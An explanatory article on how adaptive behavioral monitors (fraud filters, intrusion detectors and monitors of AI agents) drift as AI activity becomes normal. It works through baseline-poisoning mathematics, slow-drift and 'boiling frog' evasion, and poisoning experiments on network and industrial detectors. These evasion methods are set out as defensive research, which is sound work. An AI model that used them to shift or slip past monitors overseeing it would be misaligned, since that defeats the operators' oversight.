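# Behavioral monitors whose baseline of normal drifts as AI activity becomes normal

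## How a monitor learns what is normal

A behavioral monitor scores actions or sessions and flags those that depart from expected behavior. Banks run such monitors on card payments, companies on staff accounts, and AI developers on AI models that write code or browse the web. Each monitor compares new activity with a baseline, its learned description of normal activity. Many monitors learn this baseline from recent activity. As AI systems produce more of that activity, the baseline shifts, and behavior that once raised an alarm may stop raising one.

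A thief with a stolen card number, for example, has reason to spend fast, before the owner notices. Fraud teams therefore calibrate their production systems around velocity rules (*Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns*, 2026), which count how many transactions a card makes in a short time. If customers hand their shopping to AI agents (AI models that act through tools such as a browser or a payment service), an agent told to restock a kitchen might place eight orders in two minutes. The filter flags the burst and the customer confirms it. After enough weeks of this, the filter learns that bursts are ordinary and also lets through a thief who places eight orders in two minutes.

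The case is invented, but it rests on a real premise. In *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity*, Ogunsusi (2026) writes that most existing fraud detection assumes a person directly starts each transaction, an assumption that purchasing agents may break.

### The monitoring cycle

The working parts of such a monitor have changed less than one might expect since 1992, when *A Real-Time Intrusion-Detection Expert System (IDES)* described the detector that Lunt, Tamaru and colleagues had built at the research institute SRI International. One copy monitored a network of workstations at SRI, and another an FBI mainframe.

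The monitored computers sent IDES a record of each event, such as a login or a file access. IDES summarized these records into a profile of each user, covering how much processor time she used, which editors and compilers she ran, and which files she opened and at what hours. It scored each new record by how far the user's current behavior was from her profile, and it raised an alert when the score approached or passed a threshold. A security officer saw the alert on screen and had to find out what had happened. Once a day, usually at midnight, IDES added the day's activity to the profile. By default, a day's influence on the profile halved every 30 days.

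That last step makes the baseline an adaptive one, which recent data keep updating while old data lose their influence. IDES kept whole frequency distributions, but a single number is enough to show the effect. Let *b* be the baseline and *x* today's value. The nightly update is

new *b* = λ*b* + (1 − λ)*x*, with λ = 2^(−1/30) ≈ 0.977.

Suppose a card normally has two purchases in its busiest hour of the day, and a filter alerts when the count exceeds three times that baseline, or six. An agent takes over and makes eight purchases in its busiest hour every day. The filter alerts for six days. By the seventh, the baseline has risen to about 2.8 and the threshold to 8.3, so the alerts stop. After a month the baseline is 5 and the threshold is 15, so twelve purchases in an hour would not trigger an alert, though nobody decided to allow that many.

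The initial threshold depends partly on how many false alarms the operator will accept. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026), a benchmark from the company Gordon AI for fraud against agents that spend money, set its thresholds using attack-free traffic and allowed up to 10% of sessions to be flagged for review. On fresh traffic, the detectors flagged 6.5% of clean sessions and did no better than chance on eight of twenty kinds of fraud. Overcharging, for example, was hard to detect because honest and dishonest prices overlapped. In the clean traffic, 14.6% of honest purchases cost over 1.15 times the quoted price, while dishonest sellers charged between 1.15 and 1.70 times. Staying within the review limit pushed the tolerance up to 1.45 times the quoted price, and the detectors caught 3% of the overcharging sessions. They caught 11% of velocity attacks.

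Investigating alerts is the expensive step. In Srivastava and Paul's production data, the median payment was $0.007 and one human review cost 143 times as much, or about a dollar. At that price an operator will leave most alerts unreviewed, so the update step has to run without anyone having determined what the day's activity was.

### Early designs and an early warning

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) traces the idea to a 1980 technical report by James P. Anderson. Anderson reasoned that someone using a stolen account adds to its usual activity, so the intrusion might show up in audit records as use at odd hours, unusual frequency or unusual volumes of data. In 1987 Dorothy Denning turned this into a general model of intrusion detection, which SRI used to build IDES. The model's central hypothesis is that exploiting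 a system's weaknesses involves using the system abnormally, so a program with a record of normal use can detect an intruder without being given his method in advance.

The hypothesis fails when the abuse is routine. If a user regularly exploits an operating system flaw to give herself full privileges, that behavior is part of her normal statistical profile, and the monitor won't flag it. In *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, Gates and Taylor made the broader criticism that researchers had applied Denning's assumptions about a single computer to whole networks almost without change. Traffic from AI agents differs even more from the setting Denning had in mind.

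Early designers knew that users could train the system. Lunt and colleagues warned that a person planning an attack might change her behavior gradually until a different pattern counted as normal, or might "purposely broaden the spectrum" of normal behavior until it included misuse. Gradual change moves the center of the profile, while broadening widens the spread without moving the center. For example, if a user alternates idle days with frantic ones, a frantic day of copying files will look unremarkable against her profile. As a countermeasure, the SRI team planned to test how fast a user's mean and variance were changing, but in 1992 this was still future work.

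An earlier IDES prototype already let the administrator roll back a profile so that data from a real violation would not contaminate it, but this helps only after someone has noticed the violation. IDES also ran fixed rules alongside the statistics, such as one against changing another user's login scripts. These rules applied regardless of anyone's past behavior, but they covered only the misuse that someone had thought to write down.

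### Measuring a monitor's errors

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and this is the figure that the person reading the alerts experiences. It depends on a quantity outside the monitor, the base rate *p*, which is the share of all cases that are harmful. With recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, Bayes' theorem gives

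precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Axelsson worked this through for a small computer installation that logs a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching about ten records, so 20 records in a million are harmful. A detector with perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would raise 20 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, for a precision of 2%. For two thirds of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 1 in 100,000. Recall affects precision much less. At that lower false-positive rate, cutting recall from 100% to 70% lowers precision only from 67% to 58%. Axelsson expected that a security officer who met mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms.

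Researchers often also report the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is convenient because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but that also means it can hide drift. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, while a monitor with a fixed threshold sends its operator many more alerts. AUROC also doesn't depend on the base rate, so most of a detector's alerts may be false even if its AUROC is high.

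### Frozen and adaptive baselines

An operator could freeze the baseline so that it never absorbs harmful activity. But normal activity would keep changing, and the base-rate formula shows how sharply this can reduce precision. Suppose that AI agents come to produce 1% of the harmless activity in Axelsson's installation, and that a detector with a frozen baseline flags all of it. The false-positive rate is then at least 1%, and precision is at most 0.2%, or one correct alarm in 500. The detector will keep its recall only until the operator responds to the false alarms by raising the threshold or switching the monitor off.

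Updating the baseline removes those false alarms but creates the other risk. Park, Chiang and Milani (2025) observe in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* that neural-network detectors that learn from past trends can unintentionally adapt to recurring anomalies. They call the underlying difficulty the "drift-anomaly ambiguity". While normal behavior is changing, legitimate activity looks odd because it mixes old and new patterns, whereas a recurring anomaly looks regular and resembles the start of a new normal. In one of their examples, a heart monitor's trace changes when a person goes from standing to running, so a dangerous rhythm during the run has to be detected by comparison with normal running rather than standing. They argue that the ambiguity is inherent wherever drift and anomalies occur together.

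Changing the speed of the update trades false alarms against missed harm. In the card example above, the agent's bursts would keep triggering alerts for 31 days with a half-life of 180 days, compared with six days with a half-life of 30 days. The longer period means a month of needless calls to an honest customer, but also a month in which to catch a thief who keeps up the same pace, because the calculation doesn't depend on who is buying. The update rule uses only the activity itself, when it would also need information about whether that activity was harmful. Proofs about moving baselines make this limit more exact.

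How much an update can help also depends on what has changed. Data drift is a change in how often different kinds of activity occur, while the correct verdict for each kind stays the same. A holiday rush of card payments is an example. If *x* is the observed activity and *y* is the correct verdict, data drift changes the distribution P(*x*). Concept drift changes P(*y* | *x*), so the same activity now calls for a different verdict. For example, a burst of eight orders may stop being good evidence of theft because agents now shop that way. This case also involves data drift, because bursts become more common.

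Traffic can also look the same while its meaning changes, which is worse for the defender. Suppose an agent product places a steady thousand orders a night, all legitimate in January, and by June thieves have moved a tenth of them onto stolen cards. The traffic looks the same in both months, so a baseline that summarizes traffic doesn't register the change. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (Michel, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes concept drift as both harder to observe and more damaging than data drift for this reason. It treats attack detection as a worst case, because attackers change tactics just when defenders begin to track them, while new legitimate behavior keeps appearing.

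### Three ways AI changes the stream

In the card example, an AI agent acts for a person. The account is still hers, but its history now mixes two actors with different habits, and the bank may be unable to tell which of them made a given purchase. A natural response is to give the monitor information about the agent. Ogunsusi tried this on synthetic transactions and measured performance with the F1-score, which combines precision and recall. Features describing past behavior raised F1 from 52% to 67%, and adding the agent's identity, spending limits and permissions raised it only to 69%. Most of the improvement came from behavioral history, which is the part that drifts, but we can't tell from simulated fraud how much either kind of information would help at a real bank.

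AI help also changes how people behave, even when no agent touches the account. An employee with a coding assistant may open more files in an hour, run programs she never used before and work in an unfamiliar programming language. Several of IDES's measurements would change, although she is still the one using the account. Nothing in the record marks the change as AI activity, so a monitor would find it hard to distinguish from a stolen account, which also looks like a person whose habits have shifted.

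Sometimes a monitor keeps a baseline for an AI agent, which may have little history to learn from. Srivastava and Paul point out that a detector relying on history cannot block an agent for having none, because no new customer has any. An agent's behavior can also change overnight when its developer replaces the underlying model, and every copy can change at once, which rarely happens in a human workforce. An attacker can also take control of an agent that still has valid credentials. In Ogunsusi's simulation, the system detected only 72% of the cases in which an attacker had compromised a legitimate agent, compared with over 99% in each of four other attack scenarios, including one in which agents impersonated other agents.

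### Innocent drift and deliberate poisoning

Harmful behavior can enter a baseline without anyone intending it. In the traffic that Srivastava and Paul generated from measured production figures, about a fifth of payments fail, agents retry 70% of the failures, and 65% of those retries pay twice. That is roughly nine double payments per hundred attempted. Poor error handling causes these losses, with no adversary involved. A monitor that took its baseline from this traffic without screening it would learn that paying twice is normal agent behavior.

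In baseline poisoning, someone deliberately feeds the monitor activity that shifts its baseline toward accepting something harmful. Slow-drift evasion is poisoning in steps too small to raise an alert. Srivastava and Paul list this as a weakness of any detector that relies on history, because "a patient counterparty" can shift the baseline. For example, a seller who raises a price by 2% a week stays close to last month's price, but after a year he charges 2.8 times the original price. Srivastava and Paul's detectors flagged 89% of the sessions in which an attacker ratcheted upward, but the thresholds had been fitted beforehand to clean traffic, and the test covered only single sessions. A ratchet that runs for months against a baseline that updates is a harder test.

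The update rule treats an honest price rise and a dishonest one identically if the numbers match. But an attacker can deliberately steer the change toward the monitor's blind spot and keep it just below the threshold, provided that he can estimate the threshold and that enough of his activity reaches the update. Ordinary change would do this only by chance. Years of coping with innocent drift therefore don't show that a monitor would withstand even a week of deliberate drift.

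## What the mathematics says about a moving baseline

Slow-drift evasion requires repeated activity from the adversary, because each accepted step moves the baseline only a little. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how much activity is needed against one simple kind of monitor. The amount depends mostly on how much past data the monitor keeps and what share of the traffic the adversary supplies.

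### A ball around the average

In their model each action is a point in space, and its coordinates are measurements of the action. The baseline is the average *c* of *n* past points. A new point *x* counts as normal if it lies within a distance *r* of that average, so normal activity fills a ball of radius *r*. (Here *r* is a radius, not recall.) The monitor raises an alert on any point outside the ball and discards it. A point inside the ball updates the average:

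new *c* = *c* + (*x* − *c*)/*n*.

This is the nightly update from the card example, with 1/*n* in place of 1 − λ. The 30-day half-life in that example gives an *n* of about 44 daily updates.

The adversary wants to move the ball until it covers his target, a harmful action that lies outside it. He can't alter stored data, but he can send new points. The monitor discards points outside the ball, so those don't help him. Kloft and Laskov proved that his best move is to place every point on the edge of the current ball, on the straight line from the center to his target. None of these points raises an alert, and each one moves the center a distance *r*/*n* toward the target.

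Let *D* be the total shift measured in radii. If the window is fixed, meaning that the monitor drops old data as new data arrive, the shift after *i* hostile points is

*D* = *i*/*n*.

If the monitor forgets nothing, the pile of stored data grows during the attack and each hostile point counts for less than the one before. The *k*-th point moves the center by only about 1/(*n* + *k*) of a radius, and adding up these fractions gives

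*D* ≤ ln(1 + *i*/*n*).

With 1,000 stored points, shifting the baseline by 3 radii takes 3,000 hostile points against a monitor with a fixed window and about 19,100 against one that keeps every point. Shifting it by 5 radii takes 5,000 with the fixed window and about 147,000 when every point is kept.

Nelson and Joseph had found the logarithmic result in 2006. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, recounts that it grew out of his work on detecting email viruses, after he realized that his team had never considered malicious training data. His version retrains in *T* separate rounds, and the adversary has to decide how many points to send in each. Nelson showed that this is the same problem as stacking blocks so that they reach as far as possible over the edge of a cliff. Points sent early weigh the center down later, so the best plan starts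 small and enlarges the total by a constant factor each round. Shifting the ball by *D* radii then takes at least

*n*[(1 − *D*/*T*)^(−*T*) − 1]

points. For 3 radii and 1,000 stored points, that is about 34,400 points over ten rounds and 255,000 over four. Haste is expensive because no single round can move the center by a full radius.

Nelson acknowledged that this security makes such a monitor less able to follow legitimate changes in behavior as it accumulates data. Once it has stored a million points, it takes another million points of a new habit to move the average halfway to that habit. He also called it unrealistic to assume that the adversary controls all the data during the attack.

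Kloft and Laskov looked for a way to discard old data safely by changing which stored point the monitor drops. Dropping the oldest point or a random one leaves the attack about as fast as before. Dropping the point nearest to the new one preserves variety in the data, but in simulations with 100 stored points, the shift still grew in proportion to the number of hostile points. With many measurements per action, it grew faster than under the plain averaging rule. The remaining compromise was a larger *n*, which slows both the attack and legitimate adaptation.

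### An adversary with only part of the traffic

These formulas assume that every new point is hostile. That may be nearly true for a profile of one person's account after a thief has taken it over. On a busy website, harmless traffic keeps arriving and pulls the center back.

Suppose that a share ν of the new points is hostile. When the center has moved *D* radii, a hostile point pushes it 1/*n* of a radius further, while a harmless point pulls it back by *D*/*n* on average. The expected change per point is therefore

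[ν − (1 − ν)*D*]/*n*,

which is zero when *D* = ν/(1 − ν). Kloft and Laskov proved that the expected shift climbs toward this limit and never passes it, however long the attack lasts. For large *n*, individual runs stay close to the expected path.

The limit assumes that the monitor accepts all harmless points, wherever the ball has gone. In fact a moving ball leaves some harmless points outside. The monitor then rejects them, they stop pulling the center back, and the attack speeds up. So Kloft and Laskov analyzed a second version in which the monitor rejects harmless points outside the ball but reloads a safe earlier baseline whenever it is rejecting more than a share α of harmless traffic. The expected shift then stays below

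[ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)].

| Hostile share ν | Limit, in radii | Limit with α = 1% | Points needed to reach half the first limit (*n* = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.063 | about 730 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.02 | about 1,390 |
| 80% | 4 | 4.05 | about 3,470 |

The last column counts harmless and hostile points together. An adversary with 5% of the traffic can move the ball a nineteenth of a radius in total, and most of that movement happens early. To move it 3 radii, he would need 75% of the traffic. Kloft and Laskov's trials on recorded web requests closely matched the predicted shares.

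The table's upper bound far overstates what the adversary can achieve at 50% and 80%. All harmless points lie within one radius of the original center, so a ball that has moved more than two radii contains none of them. The monitor would then reject all harmless traffic, and the false-alarm limit would have triggered long before that. Even at a shift of one radius, the monitor would reject about half of the harmless points, given the model's assumption that they lie symmetrically around the original center. Against an adversary this strong, the protection comes from reloading the safe baseline.

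The relevant ν is the adversary's share of the data that feed a particular baseline. A thief who makes one in a million of a bank's payments may make 80% of the payments on one stolen card. His payments would hardly shift a bank-wide baseline, but they could shift a baseline for that card alone a long way toward his behavior. The same goes for a hijacked AI agent that does most of the work on its owner's account.

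### What the limit takes for granted

Some of the model's assumptions favor the adversary, which makes any guarantee that holds under them stronger. The adversary knows the algorithm and the ball's exact position at every moment, which few real attackers would.

Other assumptions, such as a fixed radius, favor the defender. In the journal version, Kloft and Laskov (2012) justify the fixed radius by arguing that operators usually set the threshold by hand after inspecting alarms, and that a radius learned from data could itself be poisoned.

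The model's most important assumption here is that harmless traffic comes from one unchanging distribution, centered where the ball began. Harmless points therefore pull the center back toward where it started. Growth in AI traffic breaks this assumption because the new harmless activity is centered somewhere else.

Repeating the balance calculation shows what is lost. If the center of harmless traffic has moved *m* radii toward the adversary's target, and the monitor has accepted that traffic along the way, the limit becomes

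*m* + ν/(1 − ν).

An adversary with 5% of the traffic can still pull the baseline no more than 0.053 radii from the center of harmless traffic, but that center can now move. If honest shopping agents have moved normal card activity two radii toward rapid bursts of orders, a thief who uses rapid bursts benefits from that shift without having to cause any of it.

The false-alarm limit can also be exceeded when there is no attack. If honest agents fall outside the ball and come to make up more than a share α of harmless traffic, the monitor reloads its safe baseline. That baseline flags the agents again, so the limit is exceeded again. An operator would see the same symptom if an adversary were pushing the ball away from honest customers.

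### A worked example of mixed traffic

The next calculation also drops the fixed radius, and uses invented numbers for illustration. People using a website make 10 requests a minute on average, with a standard deviation of 3. AI agents average 40, with a standard deviation of 5. The monitor sets its threshold at the mean plus three standard deviations of all recent traffic, and nobody is attacking it.

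If agents make up a share *q* of the traffic, the mean is 10 + 30*q* and the variance is

9(1 − *q*) + 25*q* + 900*q*(1 − *q*).

The last term comes from the gap of 30 requests between the two groups, squared, and it soon dwarfs the others.

| Agents' share | Mean | Standard deviation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 3.0 | 19.0 |
| 0.2% | 10.1 | 3.3 | 19.9 |
| 1% | 10.3 | 4.3 | 23.1 |
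| 5% | 11.5 | 7.2 | 33.2 |
| 20% | 16.0 | 12.5 | 53.5 |

When agents reach 5% of traffic, the mean has risen by only 1.5 requests, but the threshold has risen by more than 14, nearly all of it because the spread is wider. If the radius were fixed at 9 requests, as in Kloft and Laskov's model, the threshold would be 20.5 at the same mean.

Suppose a thief takes over a person's account and copies data at 30 requests a minute, nearly seven standard deviations above the human average. The monitor stops flagging him once agents make up more than about 3.5% of traffic. At 5%, if request rates follow a bell curve, it still flags about nine in ten agents, so for a while the operator gets many false alarms about agents and no alarm about the thief.

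The threshold also overshoots its final value, peaking at about 74 requests when agents make up two thirds of the traffic and falling back to 55 when they make up all of it. So this monitor is loosest during the transition, and at that peak it is looser than one built for agents alone.

Suppose the monitor learns only from activity it has accepted, as Kloft and Laskov's does. Its threshold starts at 19, so far below an agent's 40 requests a minute that only about one agent reading in 75,000 is low enough to pass. The threshold therefore stays just under 19 whatever share of traffic the agents take, and the monitor still catches the thief. But when agents reach 20% of traffic, it also flags a fifth of all activity on the site, and it keeps doing so. For newcomers this different, learning only from accepted activity has the same effect as freezing the baseline.

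The result changes if the new agents speed up gradually. Suppose they make up the same 20% of traffic but begin at 10 requests a minute, with the same spread as people, and speed up slowly over many updates. The monitor accepts nearly all of their activity at every stage, so the baseline keeps widening. By the time they reach 40 requests a minute, the threshold is about 53. The same final mixture of traffic can therefore leave the threshold at 19 or 53, depending only on whether the change was sudden or gradual. Filtering out rejected activity protects the baseline from sudden change, whether harmful or harmless, but does little against slow change of either kind.

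### Why unlabeled data cannot settle the question

Robust statistics offers many estimates that, unlike the average, are designed to ignore hostile points, but none can guarantee an error of zero. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) studies how to estimate the spread of data when an adversary has replaced a share ε of it. It proves that no method can guarantee a squared error below a constant times ε², even with unlimited data.

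Some such floor has to exist because the adversary can hide some differences in what harmless traffic looks like. If the probabilities that two candidate descriptions of harmless traffic give to any event differ by at most ε/(1 − ε), he can choose the contents of his share so that the total traffic looks identical in both cases. This is the same ratio as in Kloft and Laskov's limit, though here it measures probability instead of radii. At ε = 50% the ratio reaches 1, so any two descriptions can produce the same observed traffic.

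Even if nobody poisons the data, traffic can look the same while its meaning changes, as when the nightly orders moved onto stolen cards. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the extreme case, in which the pictures stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" swap. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) explains that a detector without labels can find only changes that alter the inputs.

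Visible change is also a poor sign of harm. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of pretrained models for tabular data, includes four datasets, among them bank marketing and credit default, in which the inputs had shifted but the model's accuracy had not meaningfully dropped. Every standard shift detector in the comparison separated old from new data with an AUROC of at least 0.9. Michel and colleagues measure how far each feature has moved from its initial state, so a slow drift in one direction isn't mistaken for stability. This would detect the gradual agents in the example above, but not whether they were honest.

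The card example can illustrate the tie, again with invented numbers. In January a bank sees 1,000 shopping sessions. Ten are rapid bursts, five of those are thefts, and there are no other thefts. In June it again sees 1,000 sessions, but 100 are bursts. The number of thefts in June depends on what stayed the same between January and June.

| What stayed the same | Thefts in June | Share of bursts that are thefts |
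|---|---|---|
| The chance that a burst is a theft | 50 | 50% |
| How thieves behave and how honest customers behave | about 95 | about 95% |
| The number of thefts, all of them still bursts | 5 | 5% |

All three rows fit the bank's records. In the top row, bursts of both kinds have become more common together. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and it matches data drift as defined earlier. In the middle row, thieves have become more common (label shift). The bottom row is what we would expect if honest customers had started using agents. Flagging every burst would be right in the middle row, but in the bottom row it would mostly bother honest customers. Even a million more unlabeled sessions would not help the bank tell the rows apart, because a tenth of sessions are bursts in all three.

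Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved the general result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose we know the distributions of the old labeled data and the new unlabeled data exactly. Without assumptions about the classifier, we can determine its accuracy on the new data only if our assumptions about the change leave a single possibility for P(*y* | *x*), the chance of each verdict given the activity. In their example, the same data imply one error rate under covariate shift and a different one under label shift, so no method can be right in both cases.

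*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about thresholds. It studies classifiers that may return several possible labels, with a separate threshold for each label. Its proof uses two worlds that produce the same unlabeled data, but in one of them a class also includes a region of unusual-looking cases, so it needs a higher threshold. If the class is "harmless" and the region is bursts, a rule that doesn't flag honest customers in either world has to let bursts through, even in the world where bursts are thefts. Making the rule random doesn't help, because it would still behave the same way in both worlds.

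These are worst-case results, so a method can still work in most cases. Garg and colleagues propose one themselves. It uses old data to find the confidence level below which the share of cases equals the classifier's error rate, then takes the share of new cases below that level as the new error rate. Across a range of image and text datasets, it estimated accuracy two to four times more precisely than earlier methods. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), from JPMorgan's AI research group, similarly replaces the unknown errors with estimates, and its method detected harmful shifts in several real datasets while keeping false alarms under control. Both methods need confidence or estimated error to remain linked to true error after the data changes. That may be a reasonable assumption when a camera gets blurry or a customer base ages, but it is much less safe against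 an adversary, who can look for changes that break the link.

### What breaks the tie

Old labeled data and new unlabeled data are enough to recover a classifier's accuracy on new activity under either of two assumptions, provided that the new activity stays within the range of the old. Covariate shift assumes that a given pattern of activity stays equally likely to be harmful, and label shift assumes that harmful and harmless activity each keep looking the same. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes both assumptions as restrictive, and growth in AI activity seems likely to violate both. Honest customers who adopt agents change how harmless activity looks and how likely a burst of activity is to be harmful.

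A bank could instead find out what some of the new sessions were. *Failing Loudly* (2018), a study of shift detection, suggests training a classifier to tell new data from old, having someone label the cases it most confidently calls new, and checking the original model on those. In the invented bank, this would mean investigating bursts. Among 20 bursts chosen at random, the expected number of thefts is about 10 in the top row of the table, 19 in the middle row and 1 in the bottom row. Twenty phone calls would therefore be enough to tell the rows apart, which a million unlabeled sessions could not do, as long as the answers are true.

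Setting a reliable threshold takes more labels than choosing among three explanations. Han and colleagues show that the number of labels needed per class grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many. With two classes, harmless and harmful, and 95% confidence overall, their procedure needs at least 437 labeled examples of a class to set a threshold that wrongly excludes at most 1% of that class.

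At about $1 per review in Srivastava and Paul's data, labeling 437 harmless sessions would cost less than $500. Harmful examples are much harder to get. If one session in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to check about 4.4 million random sessions to find 437. Reviewing only suspicious sessions is cheaper, but it misses harmful sessions that already look normal. An operator can therefore check a monitor's false-positive rate on new traffic fairly cheaply, but its recall may remain unknown.

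## Experiments on deliberately shifting a detector's baseline

Researchers who plant harmful actions can measure a monitor's recall, which an operator may not know. In a poisoning experiment, they choose an action that the detector flags, feed the detector poisoned data through its normal updates, and check whether it still flags the action. Early experiments used network traffic, and later ones tested neural networks that monitor industrial plants. The results conflict, and two of the conflicting studies have the same lead researcher.

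### Recorded web requests

Kloft and Laskov tested their ball-shaped baseline on 2,950 ordinary web requests recorded at the research institute Fraunhofer FIRST. For harmful actions, they used 69 attacks of 20 kinds, generated with Metasploit, a toolkit for testing a system's defenses. They described each request by how often each three-byte sequence occurred in it, which made it a point in a space of nearly 17 million dimensions. They also made the routine parts of each attack look like harmless requests, so that only the malicious content could distinguish it from them. This probably brought the attacks closer to the ball and made the adversary's task easier.

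In the first test, the adversary sent all the new traffic. The baseline held 250 requests, and each accepted request replaced the stored one most similar to it. As the theory predicted, the baseline shifted in proportion to the number of hostile requests. It moved at about half the speed that the formula gives for plain averaging. Kloft and Laskov attribute the difference to approximations they made in turning ideal points into real requests. No attack required replacing more than 35% of the stored requests (about 88).

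Kloft and Laskov then gave the adversary control of only part of the traffic, with a baseline of 1,000 requests. The 20 kinds of attack lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the ball, and hiding them would take between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, according to the formula for the limit. They simulated one of these cases, an attack on Microsoft's IIS web server with a predicted share of 15.2%. The poisoning failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%, so the bound was accurate for that attack. The simulation did not check the shares calculated for the other 19.

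### Backbone traffic and the "boiling frog"

An adversary can also make normal activity look more variable without changing its average. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, did this to a detector for Abilene, an American backbone network with 12 sites. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Because traffic on a backbone's links tends to rise and fall together, four directions captured most of the variation on Abilene. The detector treated movement along these four as normal and raised an alert when the remaining traffic was too large.

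The adversary in this study wants to flood one route with traffic without triggering an alert. During the week before the flood, he sends varying amounts of extra traffic along that route. After the detector retrains, it treats large swings on the route as normal. Lunt and colleagues warned of this kind of broadening of the baseline in 1992.

On clean data, the detector missed 4% of floods. Extra traffic averaging 4% of the route's normal volume doubled the miss rate, and 10% extra raised it to 24%. Slow poisoning was even more effective, giving a flood a 50% chance of getting through when the adversary increased the volume by 5% a week for three weeks.

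The team called this gradual version the "boiling frog", after the folktale about a frog in slowly heated water. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) explain in *ANTIDOTE* that it works because the detector retrains each week on the previous week's traffic, leaving out anything it flagged. Each week's poison therefore only has to get past a detector that earlier poison has already loosened.

The 2009 study also varied what the adversary knew. An adversary who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, could raise the share of missed floods to 38% by adding 10% to average link traffic, and to over 90% by adding about 30%. Rubinstein and colleagues considered such knowledge unrealistic and thought that 30% extra traffic would probably reveal the poisoning.

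Their defense, also called ANTIDOTE, keeps the idea of a few normal directions but measures spread by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the data from their own median. Ordinary PCA uses the variance, which a few extreme values can inflate. For example, if an adversary changes the two highest of nine invented readings (8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12) to 40, the standard deviation rises from 1.2 to 13.4, but the median absolute deviation stays at 1. ANTIDOTE also uses medians to set its alert threshold.

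Poisoning had little effect on this detector, which limited evasion on nearly all of the network's routes and rejected more of the contaminated training data than ordinary PCA did. The two performed about equally well on clean data.

Rubinstein and colleagues ran the boiling-frog test on artificial weeks of traffic with a stable pattern, because their six months of real Abilene data changed so much that ordinary PCA did not work consistently from one week to the next. They argued that a stable network is an easy case for PCA, so PCA's failure there is strong evidence against it. This is fair, but a stable network is also an easy case for ANTIDOTE, so the results don't show how well it would work against poisoning while honest traffic was also changing.

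The worked example of mixed traffic suggests how robust statistics could go wrong. AI agents made up 20% of a website's traffic, and a threshold of the mean plus three standard deviations came to 53.5 requests a minute. Using the median instead of the mean, and the median absolute deviation (scaled up by 1.486 to make it comparable) instead of the standard deviation, lowers the threshold to about 23. The monitor would then catch the thief who copies data at 30 requests a minute, but it would also flag nearly every agent. When agents reach 60% of traffic, the median-based threshold is about 78, slightly looser than the ordinary one. Robust statistics flag any minority that behaves differently, including an honest one, and they stop protecting the baseline once the newcomers are the majority.

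### Industrial signals that resisted poisoning

About a decade later, a detector for industrial plants resisted baseline shifting much better. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) studied autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on normal data reconstructs normal data well and unfamiliar data badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as an anomaly score.

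The signals came from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. The adversary controls one sensor and might report a low water level in a full tank to make the tank overflow. He knows everything about the detector, which retrains periodically on readings that raised no alert. He first feeds it a series of intermediate readings so that it won't flag the false one.

The poisoning counted as a success only if the retrained detector missed the attack and raised no false alarms on clean readings. Large shifts failed because either the poison triggered an alert or the retrained detector began to flag clean data. In one test on an artificial wave running from −1 to 1, hiding a change of 0.4 took more poison samples than there were training samples. When the detector worked on short overlapping windows, as industrial detectors usually do, poisoning could not hide any significant attack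 that pushed the wave above its normal peak.

Kravchik and Shabtai could not hide any of the ten SWaT attacks at full size, so they scaled the attacks down and were then able to hide four. The table gives attack sizes on a scale where the sensor's normal range is 1.

| False reading | Original size | Largest size hidden | Change that exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level in tank 301 falls slowly | 0.89 | 0.55 | Two more sensors |
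| Level in tank 401 set low | 0.77 | 0.35 | Halving the threshold |
| Level in tank 101 set high | 0.58 | 0.40 | Two more sensors |
| Level in tank 101 set very low | 1.21 | 0.40 | Two more sensors |

The attack on tank 401 needed no poisoning, because at its reduced size it was already below the threshold. After the changes in the last column, poisoning could not hide any of the four attacks, even at a size of 0.25.

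Kravchik and Shabtai suggest two reasons for this resistance. Physical laws tie the signals together, so a false water level conflicts with the measured flow into the tank. The network was also small, and changing its parameters enough to accept the attack disturbed its predictions for clean data.

### The same lead researcher finds the opposite

Two years later, Kravchik and a partly new team largely reversed this result in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022). They tested seven SWaT attacks. When the autoencoder processed two consecutive readings at a time, simple interpolation between normal and false readings hid all seven attacks with 1 to 11 poison samples (each a stretch of signal, not a single reading). Interpolation still hid six attacks when the window was 30 readings, using up to 39 samples.

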